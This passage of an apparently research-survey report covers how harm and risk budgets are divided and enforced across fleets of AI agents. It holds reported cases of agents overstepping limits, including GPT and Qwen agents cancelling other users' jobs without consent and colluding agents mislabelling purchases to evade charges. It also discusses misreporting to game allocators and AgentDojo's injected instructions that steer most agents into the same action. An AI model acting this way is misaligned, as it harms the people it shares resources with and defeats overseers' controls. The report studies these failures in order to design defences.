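| Step size 0.025 | −20.67 | 32.97 |
| Step size 0.10 | −15.78 | 32.75 |
| Equal shares, for comparison | −16.87 | 28.44 |

Three of the six nearby settings earn less reward than equal shares, and all six exceed the 28.76 kWh budget on average. The average reward over all seven settings is −17.26, slightly worse than equal shares. Since the search used the same three seeds as the main result, part of the reported gain may come from choosing the setting that happened to do best on those seeds. Testing the main setting on new seeds would settle this.

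The theorem also doesn't guarantee a gain, because neural networks don't meet its conditions. LiRA uses the same shares in every situation. A district might do better if responsibility shifted during peak demand, but LiRA would then have to learn a rule for setting the shares, rather than a few fixed numbers.

### SafeDiSTL: charging agents by influence

*SafeDiSTL*, also from October 2026, recalculates the division at every step. Its agents share a single reward, but they need to know which of them should change course. In the paper's main example, three robots push a package towards a destination with an obstacle in the way. One robot has to push sideways while the other two keep going forward. If all three receive the same penalty for a collision, they may all hold back and leave the package stuck.

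The designer writes the shared safety requirement in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about how something changes over time, such as "the package never touches an obstacle". A simulator then measures how far the team violates the requirement at each step. The training program adds to the episode's total only the amount by which a step's violation exceeds the worst so far, so the total equals the episode's worst violation. If the package overlaps an obstacle by 0, 2, 1 and 5 cm at four successive steps, the program adds 0, 2, 0 and 3 cm, for a total of 5 cm.

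To divide the cost of a step, the program calculates how much a small change in each agent's action would have changed the safety margin over the whole episode. If z_i is the size of that effect for agent i and Δc is the cost of the step, agent i's charge is

N · Δc · z_i / Σ_j z_j.

Suppose three robots have effects of 6, 3 and 1, and the step has a cost of 3. Their charges are 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which average 3. The program still updates λ from the team's undivided cost, so the division doesn't loosen the limit.

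This method limits the worst violation, whereas a harm budget limits the sum. After a 5 cm overlap, a later one of 4 cm adds nothing, but a harm budget would count both. The calculation also ignores direction, so it treats a robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle the same as one that pushes it in with equal effect. z_i may therefore measure influence over an accident, but it doesn't measure fault.

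The paper tests the method on three tasks with six seeds each. In the transport task, three robots push a package past one, two or three obstacles. In the navigation task, four robots pass through two narrow openings without losing contact with each other. In the traffic task, six regions regulate the flow of vehicles into a shared centre, which becomes congested above about 8,800 vehicles. For the first two tasks, the table gives the percentage of episodes in which the team reached its goal safely. For traffic, it gives completed trips as a percentage of the number completed with no limit. The column for equal charges shows the best of four versions that differ in how they measure cost and update λ. For traffic, it excludes two versions that barely reduced congestion.

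| Task | No limit | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Equal charges | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 1 obstacle | 8.8 ± 4.4 | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 5.6 ± 7.7 | 35.6 ± 9.6 |
| Transport, 2 obstacles | 2.5 ± 1.3 | 4.5 ± 0.9 | 4.1 ± 4.0 | 16.2 ± 11.0 |
| Transport, 3 obstacles | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 0.6 ± 0.7 | 3.5 ± 2.3 |
| Navigation | 0.8 ± 1.0 | 32.8 ± 8.6 | 12.0 ± 9.1 | 43.9 ± 4.4 |
| Traffic | 100 ± 1.2 | 42.5 ± 1.6 | 78.6 ± 1.8 | 71.4 ± 6.6 |

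The transport task with one obstacle gives the clearest support for unequal charges. With equal charges, the package usually avoided the obstacle but rarely reached its destination. SafeDiSTL delivered it safely about six times as often, and MACPO never delivered it. The advantage shrank as the task got harder, and with three obstacles SafeDiSTL touched an obstacle in 83% of episodes.

In the traffic task, equal charges did better. The agents completed 78.6% as many trips as with no limit, compared with 71.4% for SafeDiSTL, and both versions almost eliminated congestion. Perhaps the six regions have such similar roles that charging them differently adds little. The method for updating λ also mattered a great deal. With only that method changed, the equal-charge version completed as many trips as with no limit, but the centre was over its limit for just as long, so a poorly tuned penalty can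 do more damage than a poor division.

SafeDiSTL also needs differentiable dynamics, meaning a simulator whose equations can be used to calculate how a small change in an action affects everything that follows. Its three tasks have such simulators. Without one, a program could estimate the effects by changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulation, but this would take many more runs. The problem is harder for agents that send emails or edit databases, because an action such as deleting a record can't be changed slightly. An allocator would have to compare runs with and without each action, as it would to calculate Shapley values.

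### EQUIRIS and WALRIS: moving risk between robots

A planner can divide a risk budget without retraining the agents. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2026) adapted earlier work on risk allocation to robots that choose routes on a network of waypoints. The robots' earlier training supplies estimates of each link's length and risk. Risk is highest next to an obstacle and falls to zero at a fixed distance from it. The planner looks for the shortest routes that don't collide and that keep the total predicted risk within the budget.

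The planner usually starts by splitting the budget equally among the robots. It then moves some budget to a robot that can't reach its goal within its allocation, or that has to take a riskier detour to avoid colliding with another robot. Parimi and Williams tested two ways of moving the budget.

EQUIRIS calculates the lowest risk at which each robot can reach its goal. If a robot's budget is below that minimum, EQUIRIS raises it to the minimum by taking budget from the others in a fixed order. Suppose three robots have 4 units each, and the safest routes to their goals have risks of 6, 3 and 1. Robot 1 is 2 units short. EQUIRIS takes 1 unit from robot 2, which is all it can spare, and 1 from robot 3, leaving allocations of 6, 3 and 3.

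That solution works but may be wasteful. If robot 2's shortest route has a risk of 4, it now has to take a longer one. If robot 3's shortest route has a risk of only 2, it could have given up both units and still taken that route. WALRIS avoids such mistakes by adjusting a price on risk, as in the market for risk that Ono and Williams designed. Unlike that market, WALRIS considers only a few allocations close to each robot's current one. In this example, it could arrive at 6, 4 and 2.

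Parimi and Williams generated 1,500 problems in five environments, with 5 or 10 robots and three levels of difficulty. They ran each problem with five budgets, from the lowest risk at which all robots could reach their goals up to the risk of the shortest routes. At the tightest budget, the success rate of EQUIRIS fell to 74% in a simple two-dimensional environment and 76% in simulated indoor scenes, while the success rate of WALRIS fell less. With a slightly larger budget, both succeeded almost every time. WALRIS also found shorter routes than EQUIRIS at medium and large budgets.

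An earlier preprint, *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025), also tested a fixed equal split. On difficult problems with ten robots, this split failed every time, at every budget, because some robot always needed more than a tenth of the total. When the planner could reallocate budget, it hardly mattered whether the initial split was equal, favored robots with risky routes or favored those with short routes. For tasks with fixed minimum needs, the ability to reallocate seems to matter much more than a good initial split.

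Neither method is guaranteed to find the best routes, or to find any when some exist. EQUIRIS stops after one attempt at a transfer, and WALRIS searches only near the current allocations and stops after trying 20 prices. Planning time can also grow exponentially with the number of robots, and the tests used at most ten. More basically, the budget limits predicted risk, so if the estimates are too low, a plan that meets the budget can be more dangerous than the user allowed. Small real drones followed their routes without colliding in a demonstration, but that doesn't show whether the risk estimates were accurate.

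### What each method learns, and from what information

These methods divide different things at different times, so their scores can't show which is best. No experiment has run them all on one task.

| Method | What sets the division | Who sets it | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | Fixed limits for each agent | The designer, before training | The designer's judgement |
| LiRA | Learned shares of the penalty | A central training program | Every agent's true reward and the group's cost |
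| SafeDiSTL | Calculated charges at each step | A central training program | A simulator's equations and the team's violation |
| EQUIRIS | Transfers of risk allowance | A central planner | Each robot's lowest possible risk |
| WALRIS | A price on risk | A central planner | The length and risk of each robot's possible routes |

LiRA is the only one of these methods that learns the division itself from experience. With EQUIRIS and WALRIS, the robots learn the estimates of length and risk beforehand, and the planner works out a new division for each mission. The information each method needs also determines where it could work. LiRA suits a company that can measure what all its agents achieve and train them together. SafeDiSTL suits machines whose physics are known. EQUIRIS and WALRIS suit missions that a planner can map out before they start.

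These experiments test efficiency but not gaming, because none of them lets an agent misreport its reward, cost or needs. In MACPO and SafeDiSTL, the agents share one reward and the environment measures their costs. LiRA's agents have separate rewards, but the training program reads them directly. In EQUIRIS and WALRIS, the planner calculates every robot's options itself, even where the method resembles a market.

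The same methods could be easy to manipulate if separate principals supplied the information. In the example with two agents that want 3 units each, the first agent's principal could triple the reward figures that LiRA uses. LiRA would then treat that agent's losses as three times as important. The first agent would fall short by 0.5 units instead of 1, and the second by 1.5. Total use would still be 4 units, so a check on the budget would not detect the manipulation. With EQUIRIS, robot 1 could get 7 units by claiming that its safest route had a risk of 7 instead of 6. WALRIS has the same weakness as any market in which the agents don't pay for what they receive, since a robot could exaggerate how much longer its safer routes are.

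The experiments don't test the ratchet either. In CityLearn, each batch of experience ends before LiRA changes the shares, so an agent has nothing to gain from behaviour that would lower its later share. A test of gaming would have to let agents or their principals supply the figures, reward them over several rounds of allocation, and compare the results with those from honest reporting.

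## Simulated fleets of agents charged to one account

Dividing a penalty during training requires access to every agent's reward, which a company doesn't have for agents it buys from other firms. The company can still keep one account of the harm its fleet is allowed to cause and run a program that checks every risky action against that account. Most tests of such accounts so far have been simulations.

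### Reserving a charge before the action

The simplest account adds up past harm and stops an agent when the total reaches the budget. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes this for military AI agents. Each action has a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and an agent that has used up its budget must ask a human before it continues. But an agent's last action can exceed the budget. With a budget of 3 and 2.9 already used, an action with a score of 1 would go ahead and bring the total to 3.9.

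Mohammadi's irreversibility budget prevents this by reserving the charge first. The ledger handles each action in four steps.

1. It calculates the charge from a trusted description of the tool, not from what the agent reports.
2. It reserves the charge in the nested budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company, or refuses the action if any of the three lacks room.
3. Once the action is complete, it confirms the charge.
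4. If the agent cancels the action or a repair succeeds, it returns the reserved amount.

Suppose an agent tries to place an order with a charge of $10,000. The agent has $12,500 left in its own budget, and its workflow has $40,000 left. But the company has only $5,000 left of its $250,000, so the ledger rejects the order.

No other request may interrupt step 2, or two agents could read the same remaining budget and both spend it. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, documents 63 cases of language-model agents overspending, mostly on calls to the models themselves. Khan also ran a test in which several sub-agents drew on one counter at the same time. They overspent in all 30 runs without a lock on the counter and in none of the runs with a lock.

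A lost reply can also cause overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two agents that are each allowed one payment. Agent B pays. Agent A sends its payment, but the confirmation gets lost, so the system treats the payment as failed and gives A's allowance to B. B pays again, and then A's payment goes through, making three payments on a budget of two. The ledger must therefore keep the amount reserved until there is proof that the action didn't happen and can't happen later. If proof never comes, that part of the budget can't be used again.

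The reserved amount must also be the most that the action can use. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), a coordinator divided a computing budget among three language-model agents. The allocations stayed within the total in all 50 trials, but in one trial an agent allocated 40,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it. But large reservations block other agents' work until the ledger returns the unused part. Khan's default estimates reserved four to six times the actual cost.

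### Fifty purchasing agents and a $250,000 tolerance

Mohammadi's August 2026 study simulates 50 agents that buy supplies for one company, each for its own product line. A run has 1,000 time steps. Each agent normally has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase at each step, but a price alert raises this to 5% for 50 steps. Together, the agents make about 24 proposals outside the alert and 125 during it. The median purchase is about $15,000. On average, the company could recover 75% of the price by undoing a purchase, leaving a lasting loss of 25%. The company tolerates a total loss of $250,000 per run.

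With separate limits, each agent may spend up to $50,000 per purchase and has a cap on how often it can buy. With the shared ledger, each purchase also uses up shared budget equal to 52% of its price, because the loss exceeds 52% in only one case in twenty. The table shows the average loss as a multiple of the tolerance.

| Number of agents | Separate limits | Shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 |
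| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

With 50 agents under separate limits, the fleet overdrew in all 300 runs, even though every purchase was within those limits. With the shared ledger, the fleet never overdrew, so the chance of an overdraw is below 1.3% with 95% confidence.

The multiple of 48 follows almost directly from the design. A thousand agents lose 20 times as much as 50 do, while the tolerance stays the same. The separate limits were also never meant to add up to the tolerance. If each of the 50 agents made a single $50,000 purchase, the average loss would already be $625,000.

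A fairer comparison would give each agent a fixed share of the budget. Mohammadi lists fixed partitions among the alternatives but gives no figures for them, though the study's parameters allow a rough estimate. Each agent would get $5,000, enough for about $9,600 of purchases at a charge of 52%. The fleet would stay within the budget, but the ledger would have to refuse most purchases even on quiet days. With 1,000 agents, each could spend only about $480. Fixed shares are still useful for agents that lose contact with the ledger, because Zhu and Wang prove that these agents can safely keep spending only from amounts set aside for them beforehand.

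The shared ledger leaves about half of the tolerance unused because it reserves 52% of each price, while the average loss is 25%. A full ledger covers around 30 purchases, enough for high and low losses to largely cancel out if they are independent. Releasing the excess reserve once the actual losses are known would allow more purchases, but during an alert the budget runs out long before the losses are known.

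Waiting for losses before acting is worse. Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker that stops the whole fleet when observed losses reach the tolerance. When losses were reported instantly, the final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance. When reports were delayed by 50 steps, it was 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as bad as with no shared control.

### Who gets the budget when it runs short

A single limit on the account caps the total but lets agents draw on the budget in the order they ask. In the example of three agents with 14 units, the first agent to ask can take all 14. The total value is then 3.74 if agent 1 is first, 7.48 if agent 2 is first and 11.22 if agent 3 is first. An equal split gives 12.96. If no agent may take more than 7 units, the first two to ask get 7 each, and the average total over all orders rises from 7.48 to 10.58.

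Agents can also gain by reserving budget before they need it, so a first-come ledger isn't strategy-proof. Mohammadi suggests letting unused reservations expire.

A cap on each agent also limits how much an attacker can take. In one test, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the separate limits. All of it went through, and the fleet's loss rose to 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared ledger let only $459,000 through, however small the pieces were, because the charge depends on the amount at risk, not the number of transactions. But at the usual charge of 52% of the amount transferred, those transfers would use $239,000 of the $250,000 budget and leave almost nothing for honest agents. A cap of 5% of the budget per principal reduced the attacker's total to $200,000.

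If the cap applies to each of the 50 agents, it is $12,500, or 2.5 times an equal share of $5,000. An agent can then make a typical purchase while others are idle, which it couldn't do with a fixed equal share. The caps add up to far more than the budget, so the company still needs the limit on the total.

Giving each workflow its own budget protects one group of agents from another. When all workflows drew on the same account and one misbehaved, another completed only 48% of its work. With sub-budgets of 60% of the total for each workflow, it completed 89%. The company's total stayed within its limit in both cases.

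Refilling the budget helps honest agents, but it also helps a patient attacker. When an attacker spread its actions over three budget periods, 72% of them went through. A second limit covering the entire time, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either blocked everyone or made no difference.

The shared ledger's main drawback is that agents can do little once they have used up the budget. All routine purchases before the alert went ahead, but only 14% of purchases during the alert did, and later purchases had to wait for the next period. The ledger approved the earliest purchases during the alert, which weren't necessarily the most valuable. Halving the budget still let 93% of routine purchases through. Doubling it to $500,000 allowed more purchases during the alert, but the loss then exceeded the $250,000 tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

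Letting a human reviewer approve exceptions from a separate allowance can reduce the waiting. When a reviewer could approve up to 50 further actions per period, 93% of the purchases after the alert went ahead, which added $75,000 in exposure to loss. Mohammadi counts a loss as an overdraw only if nobody approved it, so these exceptions can't make the ledger fail the test. A company would have to check separately that its reviewers don't approve too much.

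### Charges that are too low

The ledger guarantees that the charges stay within the budget, but actual losses can still exceed it if the charges are too low. The main simulation largely avoids this problem because Mohammadi chose the distribution of losses and then set the charge at its 95th percentile. A real company doesn't know that distribution. The simulated agents are also simple random processes, so they don't rush to buy when the budget runs low or change their behaviour when the ledger refuses a request.

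Mohammadi tested the effect of wrong charges. When charges were half their correct value, the fleet overdrew in 32% of runs, about as often as with twice the budget. When charges were four times their correct value, only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead. Overcharging is easier to notice and correct because blocked work leads to complaints, while undercharging leaves no sign until the losses arrive.

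Charging different amounts for different types of action lets agents do more within the same budget. When some purchases were refundable and others final, a ledger that distinguished them allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a cap on the total price. The advantage fell to 1.2 times when the types were more alike. But lower charges for refundable purchases give agents a reason to label final ones as refundable. When colluding agents did this, they moved $1 million and the fleet overdrew in 77% of runs.

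Mohammadi's remedy is to have a trusted registry assign the type, based on the tool and the request, and to apply the highest matching charge when the type is unclear. Splitting an action into parts needs a different safeguard. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves that splitting can't lower the total charge within one account but can across several. This is another reason to give each principal a single account for all its agents.

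A percentile is also a poor charge for rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so the ledger would allow any number of such actions, even though each loses $4,000 on average. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is $80,000, which would be a much safer charge. Mohammadi notes that the ledger could use this measure instead.

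### When one event makes every loss worse

Charges can also become too low while the agents are running. Mohammadi simulated an alert that made agents buy more and cut the average recovery from 75% of the price to 25%. The average loss on those purchases rose to 75%, but the ledger still charged 52%. The fleet overdrew in 59% of runs, although the ledger showed it within budget every time.

The averages show why some runs stayed within the tolerance. A full ledger covers purchases worth about $481,000. If x is the value of those made during the alert, the expected loss is

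0.25 · (481,000 − x) + 0.75 · x.

This exceeds $250,000 when x is above about $260,000, or 54% of the purchases. Runs with more purchases before the alert had less budget left for the costly ones. The test assumes that the bad alert occurs, so the overdraw rate would be lower for a company that rarely faces one.

The mistake was using a charge based on independent purchases in normal conditions, not adding up the charges. Raising the charge when the alert begins can solve the problem, but only if the ledger detects the alert almost at once. In the main simulation, the budget covered only 14% of the purchases made during the alert, so it ran out after about seven of the 50 steps. With a detection delay of five steps, the fleet still overdrew in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never raising the charge.

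Another approach evaluates several actions together. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) describes a travel planner with one money budget for a whole trip. It tests each plan on 2,000 simulated combinations of prices, assuming that a common demand factor affects all prices, flights most and travel documents least. A plan can look affordable item by item and still fail this test, because many prices tend to rise together. An allocator could test combined harm in the same way if it had data on how strongly each action's harm depended on a shared cause.

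Adding agents doesn't average out a shared risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves this for a fleet built on one model. Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance of costing every agent $10,000, and independent accidents cost another $100 per agent on average. The expected loss is then $200 per agent. In a very large fleet, the independent losses average out to almost exactly $100 per agent, but the average total loss in the worst 5% of outcomes is still $2,100 per agent.

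Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents on one model had an average correlation of 0.68, which makes ten such agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. For agents on different models, the correlation was 0.40, and ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

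Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models from several companies the same 64 trading scenarios. After they removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded to mispricing, more capable models still behaved more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. The 21 pairs compared all come from the same seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be.

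Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices were more accurate with more language-model traders, as long as the traders had good information. When they all received the same false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

Mohammadi also looked for shared behaviour in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. About 22% of the agents' tool calls had outside effects, such as payments or deletions. In τ-bench, the effects an agent caused depended far more on its task than chance would predict. AgentDojo tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. On average, one such instruction led 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action, even though their tasks differed.

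These records support the assumption that a shared cause can make many agents act alike, but they don't show that it also makes each action harder to undo. That second effect produced the overdraws in 59% of runs, and testing for it would require data on refunds and repairs after real incidents.

### Charging for the power to act

Some agents create other agents to explore different solutions. If the ledger charges for every new agent, a broad search can use up the harm budget even if most of them never do anything risky. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes charging an agent only when it gains the ability to cause the kind of harm the budget limits. Until then, it works in a sandbox, an environment where outside controls make that harm impossible. A coding agent could edit and test a copy of the software without a charge, but it would need budget to deploy the result.

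Wang calls this method progressive risk vesting. The ledger deducts the charge when it approves an action and charges again for every retry. Human approval doesn't remove the charge. An agent can pass part of its budget to agents it creates, but the total it passes on and spends can't exceed what it had, so it gains no budget by creating them.

The budget here is a ceiling δ on the probability that any approved action causes a catastrophe. Let H_i be the event that action i does so, and a_i its charge. The charge must satisfy

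Pr(H_i | everything known before approval) ≤ a_i,

and the charges must add up to no more than δ. Then

Pr(any catastrophe) ≤ Σ Pr(H_i) ≤ E[ Σ a_i ] ≤ δ.

The first step is the union bound. The second holds because a charge that covers the risk in every possible situation also covers it on average. The third holds because the ledger caps the total of the charges at δ. The bound holds even if the agents' failures are related and the number of agents depends on what happens along the way.

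The difficult condition is that a_i must account for how the system chose the action. Suppose half of the agents that ask for approval are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A monitor that assigns 1% to each agent is right on average. But if their parent agent selects only difficult cases for action, and these are the risky ones, each action has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A ledger with a 5% budget would approve five such actions, which, if independent, would have a 9.6% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Ordinary calibration, which checks the monitor's estimates across all agents, would miss this error.

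Wang also calculates what happens when agents pass on their power to act. If each agent creates m candidates on average, and each candidate gains that power with probability s, each agent empowers m · s others on average. With three candidates per agent, that average stays below one if s is below one third. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe when failures are independent and nothing limits the number of agents.

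| Average number of agents each one empowers | Each agent has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe | Each agent has a 0.001% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | About 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

If each agent empowers fewer than one other agent on average, the chain eventually ends, and making each agent safer reduces the total risk in proportion. If the average is above one, the chain may continue forever, and in an endless chain even a very unlikely accident eventually happens. At an average of 1.4, the chance of an endless chain is 51.1%, so making each agent 500 times safer barely reduces the total risk. Real fleets are finite, and a ledger would stop the chain when the budget ran out. With a budget of 5% and a charge of 1% per agent, that would happen after five agents.

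In a separate simulation, Wang tested how much charging later improves the work. A parent agent creates several candidates, receives a noisy score for each and lets the best-scoring one act. The budget is again 5% and the charge 1%. If every candidate is charged, the parent can create at most five. If only the chosen candidate is charged, creating 14 gives the best results. Over 100,000 simulated tasks, the average result after computing costs was 5.75% better with the later charge.

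That gain is partly due to the early charge being permanent, even for candidates that the parent discarded. A ledger that returned charges for discarded candidates, as Mohammadi's does for cancelled actions, would let the parent replace weak candidates within the same 5%. The simulation contained no accidents, and Wang set the charge at 1% and assumed it was correct, so the result is about usefulness, not safety.

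An operator would have to establish that 1% from tests. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1% takes about 300 independent trials, even if nothing goes wrong in any of them. The parent agent would also have to select the actions in those trials the same way it does in real use. Wang suggests running such tests in disposable coding environments and on AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks, where a harmful action has no real victim.

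## Observed behaviour of agents and organisations that share a limit

Language-model agents, unlike Mohammadi's simulated buyers, can hoard budget, exaggerate their needs or wait for others to cut back. Researchers have begun to study how these agents behave under shared limits on computing, money, electricity or fish. No published experiment appears to have given them a shared budget of harm, so the results apply to harm budgets only by analogy. Human organisations have long worked under ceilings on harm, and some have cheated.

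### One compute budget for up to sixteen users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, tested what happens when each user has a separate agent but all the agents draw on one resource. In the main environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to manage a queue of overnight computing jobs, and the shared budget of tokens is too small for all the jobs. A team's score is the value of the jobs it finishes by morning, as a percentage of the highest value possible. The agents don't see these values and have to infer them from what users say about deadlines and consequences.

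In one scenario, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs 72 million for tests that an executive review depends on. Viktor wants 54 million for ten experiments, though the later ones add less. Omar's routine checks would take 72 million, but he says his agent can drop as many as it needs to. Rosa's software build would take 90 million, and she says it can wait until Friday.

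All the jobs start automatically. At their planned speeds, they together use 320,000 tokens a minute, so if nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after about 312 minutes. Each job needs 900 minutes, so almost nothing finishes. A much better plan is to cancel Omar's and Rosa's jobs immediately and run all of Nadia's and five of Viktor's ten, which takes 99 million tokens. Those five carry 82% of the value of Viktor's ten.

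Separate agents seldom managed anything like this. The table shows average scores across all scenarios for two Anthropic models, compared with a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

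A likely cause of the failure in the four-user scenario is that too few agents acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams also had different scenarios, which may account for some of the drop. Exaggeration doesn't explain the failure, since Omar and Rosa say openly that their work matters less.

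The GPT and Qwen agents interfered too much, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an operator who looked only at the group's total would favour agents that seize budget from others. The system let any agent cancel any job, which separate allocations would prevent. An AI model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgments against human ones.

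### Leaders and stated priorities

Some teams had a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that either gave advice or had sole control over the jobs. Every version of this team beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, the leader's team also beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users. The comparison with the coordinator isn't quite fair, because all the leaders were told to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone.

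A second environment suggests that knowing the priorities matters more than having a leader. Four agents each have to repair a piece of software and get it through shared testing machines before a release. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, against 92% and 93% for the coordinator. When a leader and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the leader dropped the lowest item at the start, both models reached 97%. Opus 5 did about as well when the agents knew the priorities but had no leader. In the hardest scenario, a leader without guidance lowered the score from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. The tests with stated priorities used only about five runs per scenario.

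Leaders can also make a team perform worse when all the agents share one goal. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared unmanaged teams with teams of ten in which one agent assigned the work. On one scientific problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the unmanaged teams' average of 76.5. Workers in the managed teams never heard from each other, so they couldn't build on one another's discoveries. That loss matters less when the main task is to decide whose work to cut.

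In Paliskara and colleagues' study of group food orders and bookings, agents often committed the group before reading a message that contained another user's request. Letting only a leader place the order did no better than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed cases with Opus 5, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. An allocator of a harm budget could similarly block an agent from committing a large part of the budget until it has seen the other agents' requests.

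A leader that knows the priorities still has to calculate how to divide the budget. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes an experiment on dividing a money budget among the stages of a project. In one version, a language model split the budget directly. In the other, it only estimated how much quality each stage would gain from each amount, and an ordinary optimisation algorithm chose the split. The algorithm preserved more of the project's quality, and its advantage grew as the budget got tighter. This is the method of equal marginal values, with a model supplying the value curves. It works because the model making the estimates has no stake in the result.

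### Exhausting a resource and leaving it idle

Much of the research on language models and common resources builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents playing fishermen who, each month for up to 12 months, choose their catches simultaneously and then talk. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version without talking, in which the lake holds at most 100 units of fish. The fish left after each catch double in number, up to that maximum, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 units.

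Five agents could therefore take 10 units each a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 units and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 they want. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of their catches.

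Newer models still overuse a shared resource when it is scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model draw electricity from a shared reserve that refills fastest when partly full. Each agent was told to keep its own supply going, and none could communicate with the others or see what they took. All three model families tested preserved the reserve when the agents' combined demand was no more than its fastest rate of refill. When demand was 20% above that rate, early requests averaged 1.21 times the rate, so on average the agents hardly cut back. By the fifth to seventh round, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest, and the agents' own supply later suffered.

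Selfishness alone doesn't explain this, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would have sustained the reserve if they gave each round 95% of the weight of the one before. The models behaved as if they gave later rounds much less weight than that. Agents would have even less reason to hold back with a harm budget that refills by a fixed amount each period, because overusing it one month wouldn't reduce the amount available the next.

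Agents can also overload a resource because they think alike. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a game in which three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit from a system that can supply only one or two. An agent wins a round by requesting when the system has room, or by staying out when it is overloaded. Larger models overloaded the system 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%, although the comparison doesn't fully control for other differences between the runs. If three agents shared a system that could supply one unit, and each requested at random a third of the time, they would overload it only 26% of the time.

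But the game's payoffs favour requesting more often than in that random baseline. When the others request only a third of the time, an agent wins more often by requesting than by staying out. The game is in equilibrium when all three agents request half the time, which overloads the system in 50% of rounds. The smaller models' result is close to this equilibrium, so only the larger models' result clearly needs another explanation. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents that reason in similar ways from the same history end up acting together.

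Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found that the same tendency wasted capacity. In one test, nine agents each had one job left and a choice of two servers. Server A had just recovered from a fault and could take six jobs, while server B could take two. After learning that A was working again, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose it in every one of 24 trials. Six jobs finished each time, although eight could have if two agents had chosen B. Any one agent that switched to B would have been certain to finish its job, compared with a two-in-three chance at A.

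All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left capacity unused in this way. Two of them, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, spread out their requests and finished more jobs when each agent had a different number, even without instructions on how to use it. If an allocator tells a fleet of identical agents that some harm budget is left, they may likewise all request it at once. Giving each agent its own share or turn would avoid that.

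*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar case outside the laboratory. Crawlers collecting training data for language models took down some small code-hosting sites with combined traffic that resembled a deliberate attack. Nobody had divided the sites' capacity among the crawlers.

### When a claim determines the share

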